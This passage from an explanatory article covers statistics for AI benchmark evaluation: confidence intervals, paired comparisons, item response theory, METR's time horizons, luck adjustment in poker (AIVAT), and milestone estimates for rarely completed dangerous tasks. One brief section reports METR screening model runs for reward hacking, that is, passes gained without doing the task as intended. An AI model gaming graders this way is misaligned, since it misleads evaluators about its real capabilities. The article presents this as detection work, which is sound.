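| 12 | 39–81% | 39–78% | 36–81% | 38–78% |
| 19 | 85–105% | 76–99% | 75–99.9% | 76–99% |
| 20 | 100–100% | 84–100% | 83–100% | 84–99.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. Both are easy to compute, so there is little reason to use the usual interval on a small test. Its faults matter most near 0% and 100%, and strong models now often score near 100%. At 100 items, though, ignoring groups of related items, as all four of these intervals do, can be a much bigger mistake. The usual interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time with independent items, but only 51% in Qiu's tests with ten templates.

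### Pooling results across groups

A hierarchical model can handle groups and small numbers together. In the version that Bowyer and colleagues use, the model being tested has an overall success rate $\theta$, and each group $t$ has its own rate $\theta_t$, drawn from a distribution around $\theta$:

$$\theta_t \sim \text{Beta}\big(d\,\theta,\; d\,(1-\theta)\big)$$

The larger $d$ is, the more alike the groups are. The correlation within a group is $\rho = 1/(d+1)$. The evaluator puts a prior on $\theta$ and $d$ and estimates both from the results of all the groups.

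This also gives better estimates for the individual groups. If $\theta$ and $d$ are known and the model passes $c$ of the $m$ items in a group, the estimate of that group's success rate is

$$\frac{d\,\theta + c}{d + m}$$

This is shrinkage, much like Laurie Shaw's adjustment for strikers. With an overall rate of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.3, $d$ is 2.33. For a group of five items, the estimate is then 0.87 instead of 1 if the model passed them all, and 0.19 instead of 0 if it passed none.

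Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues tried on simulated tests with groups, only this one had the right coverage at every size. The comparison favours it somewhat, because they generated the data from the same model they used for the analysis. Real groups may not follow a beta distribution.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat repeated attempts as a further level, with attempts grouped within tasks and tasks within scenarios such as retail or banking. At each level, they add the variance between units to the noise that remains from the level below. In a simulated example with 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, the standard error when generalizing to all similar tasks is 7.3 points. Treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks would give 2.5 points.

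They leave open how to divide a budget between tasks and attempts, but a simple rule follows from the variance formula. Let $B$ be the variance between items and $W$ the average variance between attempts at one item. If a new item costs $c$ and an attempt costs $a$, then $n$ items with $K$ attempts each cost $n(c + Ka)$, and the variance of the score is $(B + W/K)/n$. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

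$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c}{a}\cdot\frac{W}{B}}$$

If $W$ is twice $B$ and an item costs as much as eight attempts, the best choice is four attempts per item. When the items already exist and cost nothing, it is still best to use every item before repeating any. At $4,000 per contract, several attempts at each are easy to justify.

An evaluator who runs every item only once can't tell how much of the result is run-to-run noise. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If the five results for each task always agreed, one run of each would give the exact score, but the evaluator couldn't know that from one run. The paper's method therefore reserves part of the budget for repeat runs, which are chosen before any results are available.

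The number of tasks needed also depends on how far apart the competing models are. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) used published results to find the smallest share of tasks that would have led to nearly the same decisions about which agent is better. For AppWorld, 15% of the tasks were enough, while SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough, because more than a quarter of the comparisons remained undecided. When only leads of at least ten points counted, 35% was enough.

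### Comparing two models on the same items

Two strikers never take the same shot, so an analyst has to estimate what one would have done with the other's chances. Two AI models can attempt exactly the same items. If both find the same items hard, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores, and the effect largely cancels in the difference. A paired comparison uses this by calculating the difference on each item first:

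$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to pass the same items. In one of Miller's examples, the success probabilities are known and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two models' probabilities have a correlation of 0.5. He states that pairing cuts the variance by a third, but his formula gives a half.

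Suppose two equally good models each have a success probability of 0.9 on the easy items of the earlier 100-item test and 0.3 on the hard ones. If each model gets its own random selection of items, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 6.9 points. Giving both models the same items reduces this to 5.5 points. The remaining variation is run-to-run noise, so averaging each model's score over nine runs reduces the standard deviation to 1.8 points.

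Wang gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when models solve about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate scores, averaged over runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired and averaged over runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

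Pairing or averaging alone reduces the smallest detectable difference only from 11 points to 8. Together they reduce it to between 2 and 4 points, because pairing removes most of the item-sampling noise and averaging removes most of the run-to-run noise.

To find out how general this is, Wang compared every pair of models with similar scores on many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs. When each model answers every question once, the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. Without pairing, it would be about 1.4 times as large.

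Wang explains this with a simple theory. Suppose that two models have the same success probability as each other on every item, and that these probabilities follow a $\text{Beta}(p, 1-p)$ distribution across items, where $p$ is the average score. Most items are then either very easy or very hard. A single score has variance $p(1-p)$. Differences between items account for half of this, $p(1-p)/2$, and run-to-run variation accounts for the other half. In the paired difference, the between-item half cancels and the two models' run-to-run halves add up, so the variance is also $p(1-p)$.

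Wang also found that after pairing, run-to-run noise is usually larger than item-sampling noise. On MATH-500, the standard error from the choice of items was typically less than half the run-to-run standard error, so the choice of items caused less than a fifth of the total variance. Averaging over repeated runs can remove the rest. A few runs may be enough for a single model's score, but many more are often worthwhile when comparing similar models.

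The effect is strongest when the two models are closely related. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the run-to-run standard error. With one attempt per task, the difference between the versions was 1.7 standard errors from zero, which is not quite significant. Averaging the results of five successive training checkpoints raised this to 3.5.

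At a low temperature, however, the models' answers varied less, and item-sampling noise made up most of the total noise on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The theory also fits poorly when models score close to chance, as weak models do on multiple-choice tests. Wang did not correct for groups of related items, so the error bars may be too small on benchmarks that contain them.

A published error bar for a difference between two scores may also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared two versions of a model on 104 banking tasks, where further training raised the success rate from 47.9% to 62.4%. The two scores have standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points, but the standard error of the 14.5-point difference is only 1.2. With 20 attempts per task, run-to-run noise alone would give about 1.1 points, so the 1.2 probably applies only to these 104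 tasks. The standard error would be larger if the result were generalized to other banking tasks, since the observed success rate rose on 69 tasks and fell on 28.

Groups matter less in a paired comparison, as long as one model's lead is about the same in every group. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models among the top ten on MMLU-Pro, treating the benchmark's 14 subjects as groups. The median design effect was 1.9, which makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large. But two of the nine pairs had design effects of 6.7 and 31.5, because one model's lead came mostly from a few subjects. These estimates are rough because there are so few subjects, and they matter only when the question is how the models would compare on other subjects.

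## Predicting success from task difficulty

Repeated runs can estimate an AI model's success probability only on items it has already attempted. An xG model can estimate the chance of scoring from a shot nobody has taken, because it is fitted to data on how distance, angle and defenders affected other shots. The closest counterpart in AI evaluation is a function, fitted to the results of many AI models, that predicts success on an item from the item's features.

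### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, is the usual starting point. It gives every test taker an ability and every item a difficulty, and estimates them all together from a table of who passed what. In the simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter logistic model, a test taker with ability $\theta$ has a probability $p_i$ of passing item $i$, where

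$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \theta - b_i$$

and $b_i$ is the item's difficulty. This is the logistic formula from xG, with one number for the item and one for the test taker in place of the features of the shot. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%.

Suppose a test has three items with difficulties of −1, 0 and 2. An AI model with an ability of 1 passes them with probabilities of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.27, so its expected score is 1.88. For a model with an ability of 0, the probabilities are 0.73, 0.50 and 0.12, and the expected score is 1.35.

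The two-parameter logistic model adds a discrimination $a_i$, which controls how sharply an item separates strong test takers from weak ones:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = a_i(\theta - b_i)$$

If the item with a difficulty of 0 has a discrimination of 3, the stronger model passes it 95% of the time and the weaker one 50%. If its discrimination is 0.2, the stronger model passes it only 55% of the time and the weaker one still 50%, so a pass is very weak evidence of ability. Items with wrong answer keys tend to have low discrimination, so *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) suggests that taking discrimination into account could reduce the effect of mislabeled items.

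In both versions, a model with more ability has a better chance on every item, as long as all discriminations are positive. But real models have individual strengths. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) allows for these by giving each model and each item a position in an abstract space. The log-odds depend on the distance between the two positions, as well as on ability and difficulty.

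All these difficulties come from other models' results on the same item. That works for an established benchmark, but a new item has no results yet, so success on it has to be predicted from the item's features.

### Human time in place of distance

METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models, uses a single feature, which is how long the task takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people between one second and 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and each AI model attempted each task about eight times. For each AI model, the researchers then fitted

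$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log h - \log t)$$

where $t$ is the task's human time, an average over the people who succeeded. The slope $\beta$ describes how quickly the model's success falls off as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the model has a 50% chance, and $h$ is called its time horizon.

OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes. Models typically reached 80% success only on tasks about a fifth as long as their time horizon. If that ratio holds for o3, its odds of success fall by a factor of four each time task length increases fivefold. It would pass 80% of 22-minute tasks, 50% of 110-minute tasks and 20% of tasks that take about nine hours.

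The logarithm of the time a task takes humans explained about 80% of the variation in success rates between tasks. But those success rates were averages over all the AI models, and the line was fitted to the same tasks, so predicting one model's result on a new task is harder.

### How well human time predicts

A fairer test is to fit the curve without some of the tasks and then predict the results on them. METR (2026) did this in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time. Of about a dozen curves, a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently added more noise than information.

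Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, then improved on the common slope by letting difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve instead of a straight line. On held-out task families, the curve beat the straight line on all twelve of their measures, with most of the gain coming from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the two versions give nearly the same results.

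The flexible curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in the collection is barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

Tasks that take people about the same time can also differ a lot in how likely a model is to succeed. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all fails if human time fully determined the success probability and the runs were independent. In METR's data, 83% were. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another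 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

For these tasks, a single run is a better guide than the prediction. Suppose GPT-5's success probabilities are 1, 0 and 0.5 in the three groups. Using the prediction of 0.5 to estimate every task's true probability gives a mean squared error of 0.167. Using the result of one run, as 1 or 0, gives 0.083. Shrinking that result toward the prediction, to 0.83 after a pass and 0.17 after a fail, reduces the error to 0.056.

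In football, the predicted chance of scoring is usually a better guide than the actual result, because players differ little in finishing and a goal is weak evidence of how good the chance was. AI models often differ a great deal on tasks that seem equally difficult. An evaluator who replaced their results with predictions based on how long the tasks take humans would remove some luck but lose more information.

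### Whose time, and on which tasks?

Time horizons also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) expanded the collection to 228 tasks and revised some of the old ones. Although neither model had changed, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random noise in the runs.

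The human times are also rough. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. Its analysis suggests that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals of the models' time horizons by 14%. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10%, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon.

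The time a task takes also depends on who does it. On a few real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One task would have looked easy judging by the maintainer's time of five minutes, but a contractor took 93 minutes, and AI models failed it every time in about 30 attempts.

Since timing people is expensive, *BRIDGE* (2026) instead estimates difficulty from AI models' results, calibrates the scale against known human times, and predicts how long people would need for the tasks in a new benchmark. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found would be a problem for this method, because a task of that difficulty could take a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes.

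By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that the best models could not do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest revision in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revision adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Task length alone would not have predicted this, since models can complete long programming tasks.

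### Rating what a task demands

Richer xG models include defenders and the goalkeeper as well as shot distance. AI tasks can similarly be rated on several demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a collection of items rated on 18 scales for the knowledge and kinds of thinking they require. Each scale starts at 0, for a negligible demand, and has no upper limit. The first version has 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026).

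The ratings can be used by an assessor, a separate program that predicts whether a given AI system will pass a given item before the system attempts it. *General Scales* reports that an assessor using the 18 ratings, plus one for how hard the answer is to guess, predicts well even on tasks and benchmarks it was not trained on.

*Beyond Scores* (2026) tests a related method, which extends item response theory from one ability to many and records which abilities each mathematics question requires. The researchers measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen fail. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC averaged above 0.81 on held-out questions from the same benchmark. It was between 0.77 and 0.81 when the abilities were estimated on one benchmark and the questions came from another.

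These results are useful but not enough to support an expected score. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged but halve the expected number of passes. An assessor also needs the calibration check that analysts apply to xG. The held-out questions from the same benchmark were a random tenth, so some probably closely resembled questions among the rest. Leaving out whole families of tasks, as METR did, is a harder test.

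Other assessors need less preparation. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) predicts success from the text of the question, including on questions from a different setting. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) tests a new model on a small set of reference items. A general assessor then combines those results with features of the next item to predict success. On items similar to its training data, this assessor did about as well as assessors built for a single model using many more of its results.

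Even the best assessor can't predict the luck in a single run. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) describes the ideal assessor as one whose only errors come from the randomness of the system it predicts. In the simplified GPT-5 example, such an assessor would predict single results with a mean squared error of 0.083. Always predicting 50% gives an error of 0.25, so better features could in principle remove two thirds of that error.

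### When every model takes the same items

Adjusting for difficulty doesn't help to rank models that have all attempted the same benchmark. Suppose a difficulty model predicts that the average AI model will pass 60 of 100 items. Model A passes 66 and model B passes 62, so A is 6 above the prediction and B is 2 above. The gap between them is still four points, and it contains as much luck as before.

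In football, two teams' xG totals differ because the teams had different chances. On a fixed benchmark, all models attempt the same tasks, so their expected scores, calculated for an average model, are identical. Models differ only in how far they score above or below that expectation, which corresponds to goals above expectation in football and mixes skill with luck.

It might still seem that a model deserves extra credit for passing the hard items. In the Rasch model it doesn't. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the model passes item $i$ and 0 if it fails. If the difficulties are known, the logarithm of the probability of its results is

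$$\ln L = \theta\sum_i s_i \;-\; \sum_i s_i b_i \;-\; \sum_i \ln\!\left(1+e^{\theta-b_i}\right)$$

The ability estimate is the value of $\theta$ that maximizes this expression. The middle term does not contain $\theta$, so the results affect the estimate only through $\sum s_i$, the number of passes. At the best value of $\theta$, the expected number of passes equals the actual number.

In the three-item test, any model with two passes gets an ability estimate of 1.24. A model that passes the two harder items gets no higher an estimate than one that passes the two easier items, because failing the easiest item counts against it as much as passing the hardest counts in its favor. But passing only the two harder items is suspicious, because at any ability level that result is $e^{2-(-1)} = e^3$, or about 20, times less likely than passing only the two easier ones.

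The two-parameter model replaces the number of passes with $\sum a_i s_i$, so rankings can change. Even then, a hard item counts for more than an easy one only if it has a higher discrimination. This weighting can reduce noise, but the score no longer estimates capability, which counts every item equally.

METR's original curve has a separate slope for each AI model, so passing more tasks can lower a model's time horizon. METR tested this by altering the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. With one fixed slope for all models, extra passes can never lower the horizon.

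### When models take different items

Difficulty adjustment is useful when AI models attempt items of different difficulty, just as football teams get chances of different quality. Suppose an average model passes 90% of easy items and 30% of hard ones. Model A attempts 80 easy and 20 hard items and passes 80 in total. Model B attempts 20 easy and 80 hard items and passes 50. A has the higher score, but an average model would have passed 78 of A's items and only 42 of B's.

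Solving the Rasch model for each gives A an ability of 0.18 and B 0.41, with the average model at 0. On a common test with 50 easy and 50 hard items, A's expected score is about 63 and B's is about 66. The adjustment removes a large, misleading gap, but it doesn't remove luck. The three-point difference has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so it is still unclear which model is better.

This situation is common, because developers report results on different benchmarks and old benchmarks go out of use. Nguyen and Fithian point to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one measure. It also arises in adaptive tests such as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, which chooses items to suit each model's estimated ability, so the raw share of passes would be meaningless unless adjusted for difficulty.

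The adjustment's accuracy depends on how well the sets of items are linked. If no model had attempted both easy and hard items, the results would not show how much harder the hard ones were. Features such as how long an item takes a human can supply the link, but they introduce their own errors.

### When a model passes an item it should fail

A difficulty model can also identify results worth checking. If an AI model passes an item that it had a 5% predicted chance of passing, the obvious explanation is luck, since a benchmark with 100 such items should produce about five of these passes per run.

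An evaluator can test this by running the item again. If the true probability is 5%, three or more passes in ten new attempts would happen only about 1% of the time. The evaluator should leave the original pass out of the count, because that pass is the reason they chose the item.

If the model keeps passing, luck is no longer a good explanation, but several others remain. The model may have a narrow skill that its overall ability does not reflect. It may have seen the answer during training. The grader may accept wrong answers. Or the difficulty model may be wrong about the item, for instance because the human time was a poor estimate. All of these produce repeated passes, so more repetitions can't tell them apart.

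METR found a case of this kind with Claude Opus 4.6. The model passed every attempt at a task that involved training a small chatbot, which its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had never passed. It also improved sharply on several other tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems whose statements and solutions are public. Without the public tasks, its time horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

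An obvious suspicion was that the task had leaked into the training data, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR also noted that Opus 4.6 did well on other tasks that involve optimizing a program, which suggests a narrow skill. The second point is more informative, because a memorized answer should not help with a different problem. Rewriting an item so that it needs the same skill but has a new answer also tests for memorization.

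To find a flawed grader, someone has to look at what the model did. METR searches its runs for reward hacking, where a model gets a pass without doing the task as intended. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR changes a score. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR also revised or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to hack or wrongly scored.

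### The average of which models?

A Rasch ability has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. An analyst therefore has to fix the scale, often by setting the average ability in the pool to zero. The same question of who counts as average arose with finishing skill, but the pool of AI models changes much faster than the pool of footballers.

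Suppose the average ability in the pool rises by 1. If the average model used to pass an item 27% of the time, it now passes that item half the time. An unchanged model drops by 1 on the new scale. A model with 66 passes is 6 above expectation when the average is 60, but 14 below once newer models have raised the average to 80.

Keeping a fixed group of reference models avoids this, but each model in the group has to attempt every new item, and companies withdraw old models. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

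Measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people gives a scale that does not change when a new AI model is released. Kwa and colleagues consider this an advantage over ordinary item response theory, where a model's ability score can depend on which other models are tested. But the scale can change as people's tools improve. The professionals who attempted RE-Bench could use AI tools, and with better tools the same tasks would probably take them less time.

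Human time may also contribute less to METR's time horizons than it seems to. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their item-response model and found that they matched the horizons almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.996. The horizons therefore largely measure overall success on METR's tasks, and human time mostly sets the units. The match may not hold for tasks longer than the current 30 hours.

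Demand ratings depend less on any one group of models, since a question requires the same knowledge whoever answers it. An assessor must still learn from some models' results how those demands affect success, and one trained on last year's models may underestimate how often this year's succeed. The old baseline is therefore better for measuring progress over time, while the current pool is better for finding out whether a new model stands out among its rivals.

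## Using partial progress within a run

Repeated runs and difficulty models reduce each attempt to a pass or a fail. But an AI agent may take hundreds of steps in one attempt, and an evaluator can sometimes learn from those steps whether the result was lucky. Poker researchers have used this kind of information since 2006, with a guarantee that xG lacks. More recently, AI safety researchers have split long tasks into stages to estimate success rates that are too low to measure directly.

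### Subtracting the luck of the cards

Suppose a poker player is in a hand that would earn her 0 chips on average. The dealer turns over a card that raises her average result to 6 chips, and she goes on to win 8. The 6-chip gain from the card was luck, so her adjusted result is +2.

This calculation needs a value function, which is a rule that estimates a player's average final result from any point in the game. Write $u(a)$ for the estimate after a chance event with outcome $a$, and $o$ for the outcome that actually occurred. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, give the correction for the event as

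$$\operatorname{E}[u(a)] - u(o)$$

where E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the correction is 0 − 6 = −6. An evaluator adds one correction for each chance event in the hand. These corrections are control variates: they average zero, and they cancel part of the random variation in the result.

To see why they average zero, suppose that the good card comes a quarter of the time and that any other card lowers the player's average result to −2. The table shows what happens when the evaluator gets something wrong:

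| Evaluator's assumptions | Correction after the good card | Correction after another card | Average correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | −6 | +2 | 0 |
| Good card worth +10 instead of +6 | −9 | +3 | 0 |
| Good card comes half the time | −4 | +4 | +2 |

With the wrong value for the good card, the corrections are too large, but they still cancel out over many hands because the average of $u(o)$ equals $\operatorname{E}[u(a)]$ whatever values $u$ assigns. A bad value function therefore adds noise without favoring anyone. Wrong probabilities do more harm. In the last row, the player's adjusted result is 2 chips too high per hand, however many hands she plays. The method works in poker because everyone knows the probability of each card.

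### From cards to players' choices

The first technique of this kind, DIVAT (2006), calculated its values by assuming that all players followed a given strategy. *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (White and Bowling, 2009) introduced MIVAT, which learns the value function from records of past play, so no expert has to define it. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that MIVAT lowered the standard deviation by up to 62% in two-player poker with fixed bet sizes, but by only 23% in the no-limit game, where players choose how much to bet.

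MIVAT corrects only for chance events such as the deal. Good poker players also randomize their decisions, for example by bluffing some of the time, which adds more luck to the results. AIVAT corrects for part of this luck when the evaluator knows one player's strategy, as is often the case with a computer program. The evaluator then knows the probability of each of that player's choices and can correct for them in the same way as for the deal.

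AIVAT also averages the result over all the private cards that the program could have held, given the betting. The opponent couldn't see those cards and would have acted the same way, so one hand provides information about many. Burch and colleagues compared the methods on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em:

| Method | Standard deviation per hand (chips) | Hands as informative as 100 unadjusted ones |
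|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 26.0 | 100 |
| MIVAT | 21.3 | 67 |
| MIVAT with averaging over private cards | 16.1 | 38 |
| AIVAT | 8.1 | 10 |

AIVAT made nine out of ten hands unnecessary even with a crude value function, taken from a simplified game that treated most card situations as identical. A better value function can help much more. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game made for research, Burch and colleagues had almost perfect values for two players who followed the same strategy, and AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation. When they replaced one player with a program that called or raised at random, the values no longer fitted the game as well, and the reduction fell to between 48% and 75%, depending on whose strategy the evaluator knew.

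The saving matters most in matches against humans. In 2015, a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). Professionals consider that a huge margin, yet it was only borderline statistically significant.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) explains that the organizers had already tried to reduce luck with duplicate hands. Two humans play the program in separate rooms with the cards swapped, so neither side gets better cards overall. This resembles testing two AI models on the same items, but in poker it reduces luck only modestly. If AIVAT had worked as well for Claudico as in the hold'em experiment, the margin would have been about six standard errors instead of about two.

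A year later, the program DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. By chip count it won 49 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95% interval of ±22. AIVAT gave almost the same win rate with an interval of ±4. Reaching that precision by chip count would have taken about 30 times as many hands. Schmid credits the extra precision to DeepStack's own value estimates, which were much more accurate than those in the earlier experiments.

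### Language models at the poker table

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, used AIVAT to test language models against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman poker program. Each model played 5,000 hands. These are some of the results, in big blinds per 100 hands:

| Player | Chips won | Adjusted for luck | Standard error of the adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
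| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| A program that always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |

By raw chip count, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat a superhuman opponent by far more than the 5 or so big blinds per 100 hands that strong professionals typically win. After the adjustment, both were clearly losing. Judging by the spread of results in the earlier hold'em experiment and the DeepStack match, a chip count over 5,000 hands has a standard error of between 18 and 34 big blinds per 100 hands, so large swings are expected.

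The benchmark's detailed figures show where GPT-5.4's luck came from. Averaging over the cards that GTO Wizard AI might have held lowers the result from +29.05 to +5.52. Subtracting 9.59 for lucky cards and 13.77 for GTO Wizard AI's random choices then leaves −17.84. The evaluators can make these adjustments without knowing GPT-5.4's strategy because they know its opponent's. The score still includes luck from GPT-5.4's own random choices.

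Playing more hands instead of adjusting for luck would have been expensive. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands cost $1,915 and took 636 hours to run, so ten times as many would have cost over $19,000. The adjusted scores still don't show which model is best, because the top three are within 4.4 big blinds of each other and the difference between any two has a standard error of roughly 5.

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) used the same benchmark to test whether written guidance from poker experts helps language models. With the guidance, GPT-5.5 lost 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands instead of 13.2. A 5,000-hand match would be too short to detect an improvement of that size from chip counts alone.

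### Choosing the value function after the match

AIVAT's guarantee holds only if the evaluator chooses the value function before seeing the results. Suppose the evaluator in the first example already knows that the good card came. Lowering that card's assumed value from +6 to +2 changes the correction from −6 to −3 and raises the player's adjusted result from +2 to +5. The corrections still average zero over all the cards that might have come, but the evaluator has picked the value function to suit the card that did come.

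Kim and Sandholm tested how far this could go, using 10,000 published hands from a match between professionals and the six-player poker program Pluribus. They let the value function assign a separate number to every situation in the data and adjusted those numbers to make the results vary as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss.

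In a second experiment, they tuned the value function separately for each claim they wanted to support. They "proved" that every player had won and that every player had lost, with overwhelming statistical significance each time. They say they know of no published use of AIVAT that made this mistake. The original analysis of Pluribus did not make it. In that analysis, the program lost 7 big blinds per 100 hands by chip count (standard error 8.8) and won 4.8 after adjustment (standard error 2.5).

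Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands for which the value function is uncertain. They report that this reduces the number of hands needed by 43% compared with their own unweighted estimator, which was noisier than simply counting chips. Compared with counting chips, the reduction is about 27%. The weights can introduce a bias, which Kim and Sandholm estimate at 0.3 big blinds per 100 hands.

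### Why football has no such guarantee

An xG value replaces the outcome of a shot, while AIVAT keeps the outcome of a poker hand and adds a correction to it. An error in an xG value therefore carries over into the team's total, but a similar error in AIVAT's value function only makes the results noisier.

Football analysts can't use the same correction because they don't know the probabilities of the chance events. Nobody can list all the ways a cross might have bounced and how likely each one was, as one can for draws from a 52-card deck. AIVAT also still credits a player for using a good card well, whereas xG leaves out finishing skill.

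Some AI evaluations outside games do include a quantity whose average is known, or nearly so. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) considers tests in which people compare the responses of two models. Human ratings are expensive, so the method combines them with cheaper ratings from an AI judge. If $z$ is a human rating, $\hat z$ is the AI judge's rating of the same pair and $\mu$ is the AI judge's average over all pairs, the adjusted rating is

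$$z - \alpha(\hat z - \mu)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose people prefer model A in 62% of the pairs they rate. The AI judge prefers A in 60% of those pairs but in only 55% of all pairs, which suggests that the human-rated pairs happened to favor A. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the estimate falls to 62 − 0.6 × 5 = 59%.

The AI judge has to agree with people often enough to be useful, but it doesn't have to be accurate, because any constant preference cancels in $\hat z - \mu$. With the best choice of $\alpha$, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's, so a correlation of 0.6 removes 36%. The adjustment corrects for luck in which pairs people rated, but not for luck in what the models wrote.

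### Multiplying milestones

Most agent tasks don't have known probabilities, as card games do. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed another way to use partial progress, aimed at dangerous tasks that an agent rarely completes. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an evaluator needs about 1,000 attempts on average to see it succeed once. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes the proposal and reports tests of it.

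The evaluator splits the task into milestones, such as repairing a program and then using its output in a calculation. Write $M_i$ for the completion of milestone $i$ out of $n$. If the agent can solve the task only by completing every milestone in order, then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(M_{i+1}\mid M_i)$$

To estimate each factor, the evaluator starts the agent at a point where the earlier milestones are already complete and counts how often it reaches the next one. The starting point can be a human-written solution or one of the agent's own successful attempts. (Phuong and colleagues combined the milestone rates with a Bayesian method, which this formula simplifies.)

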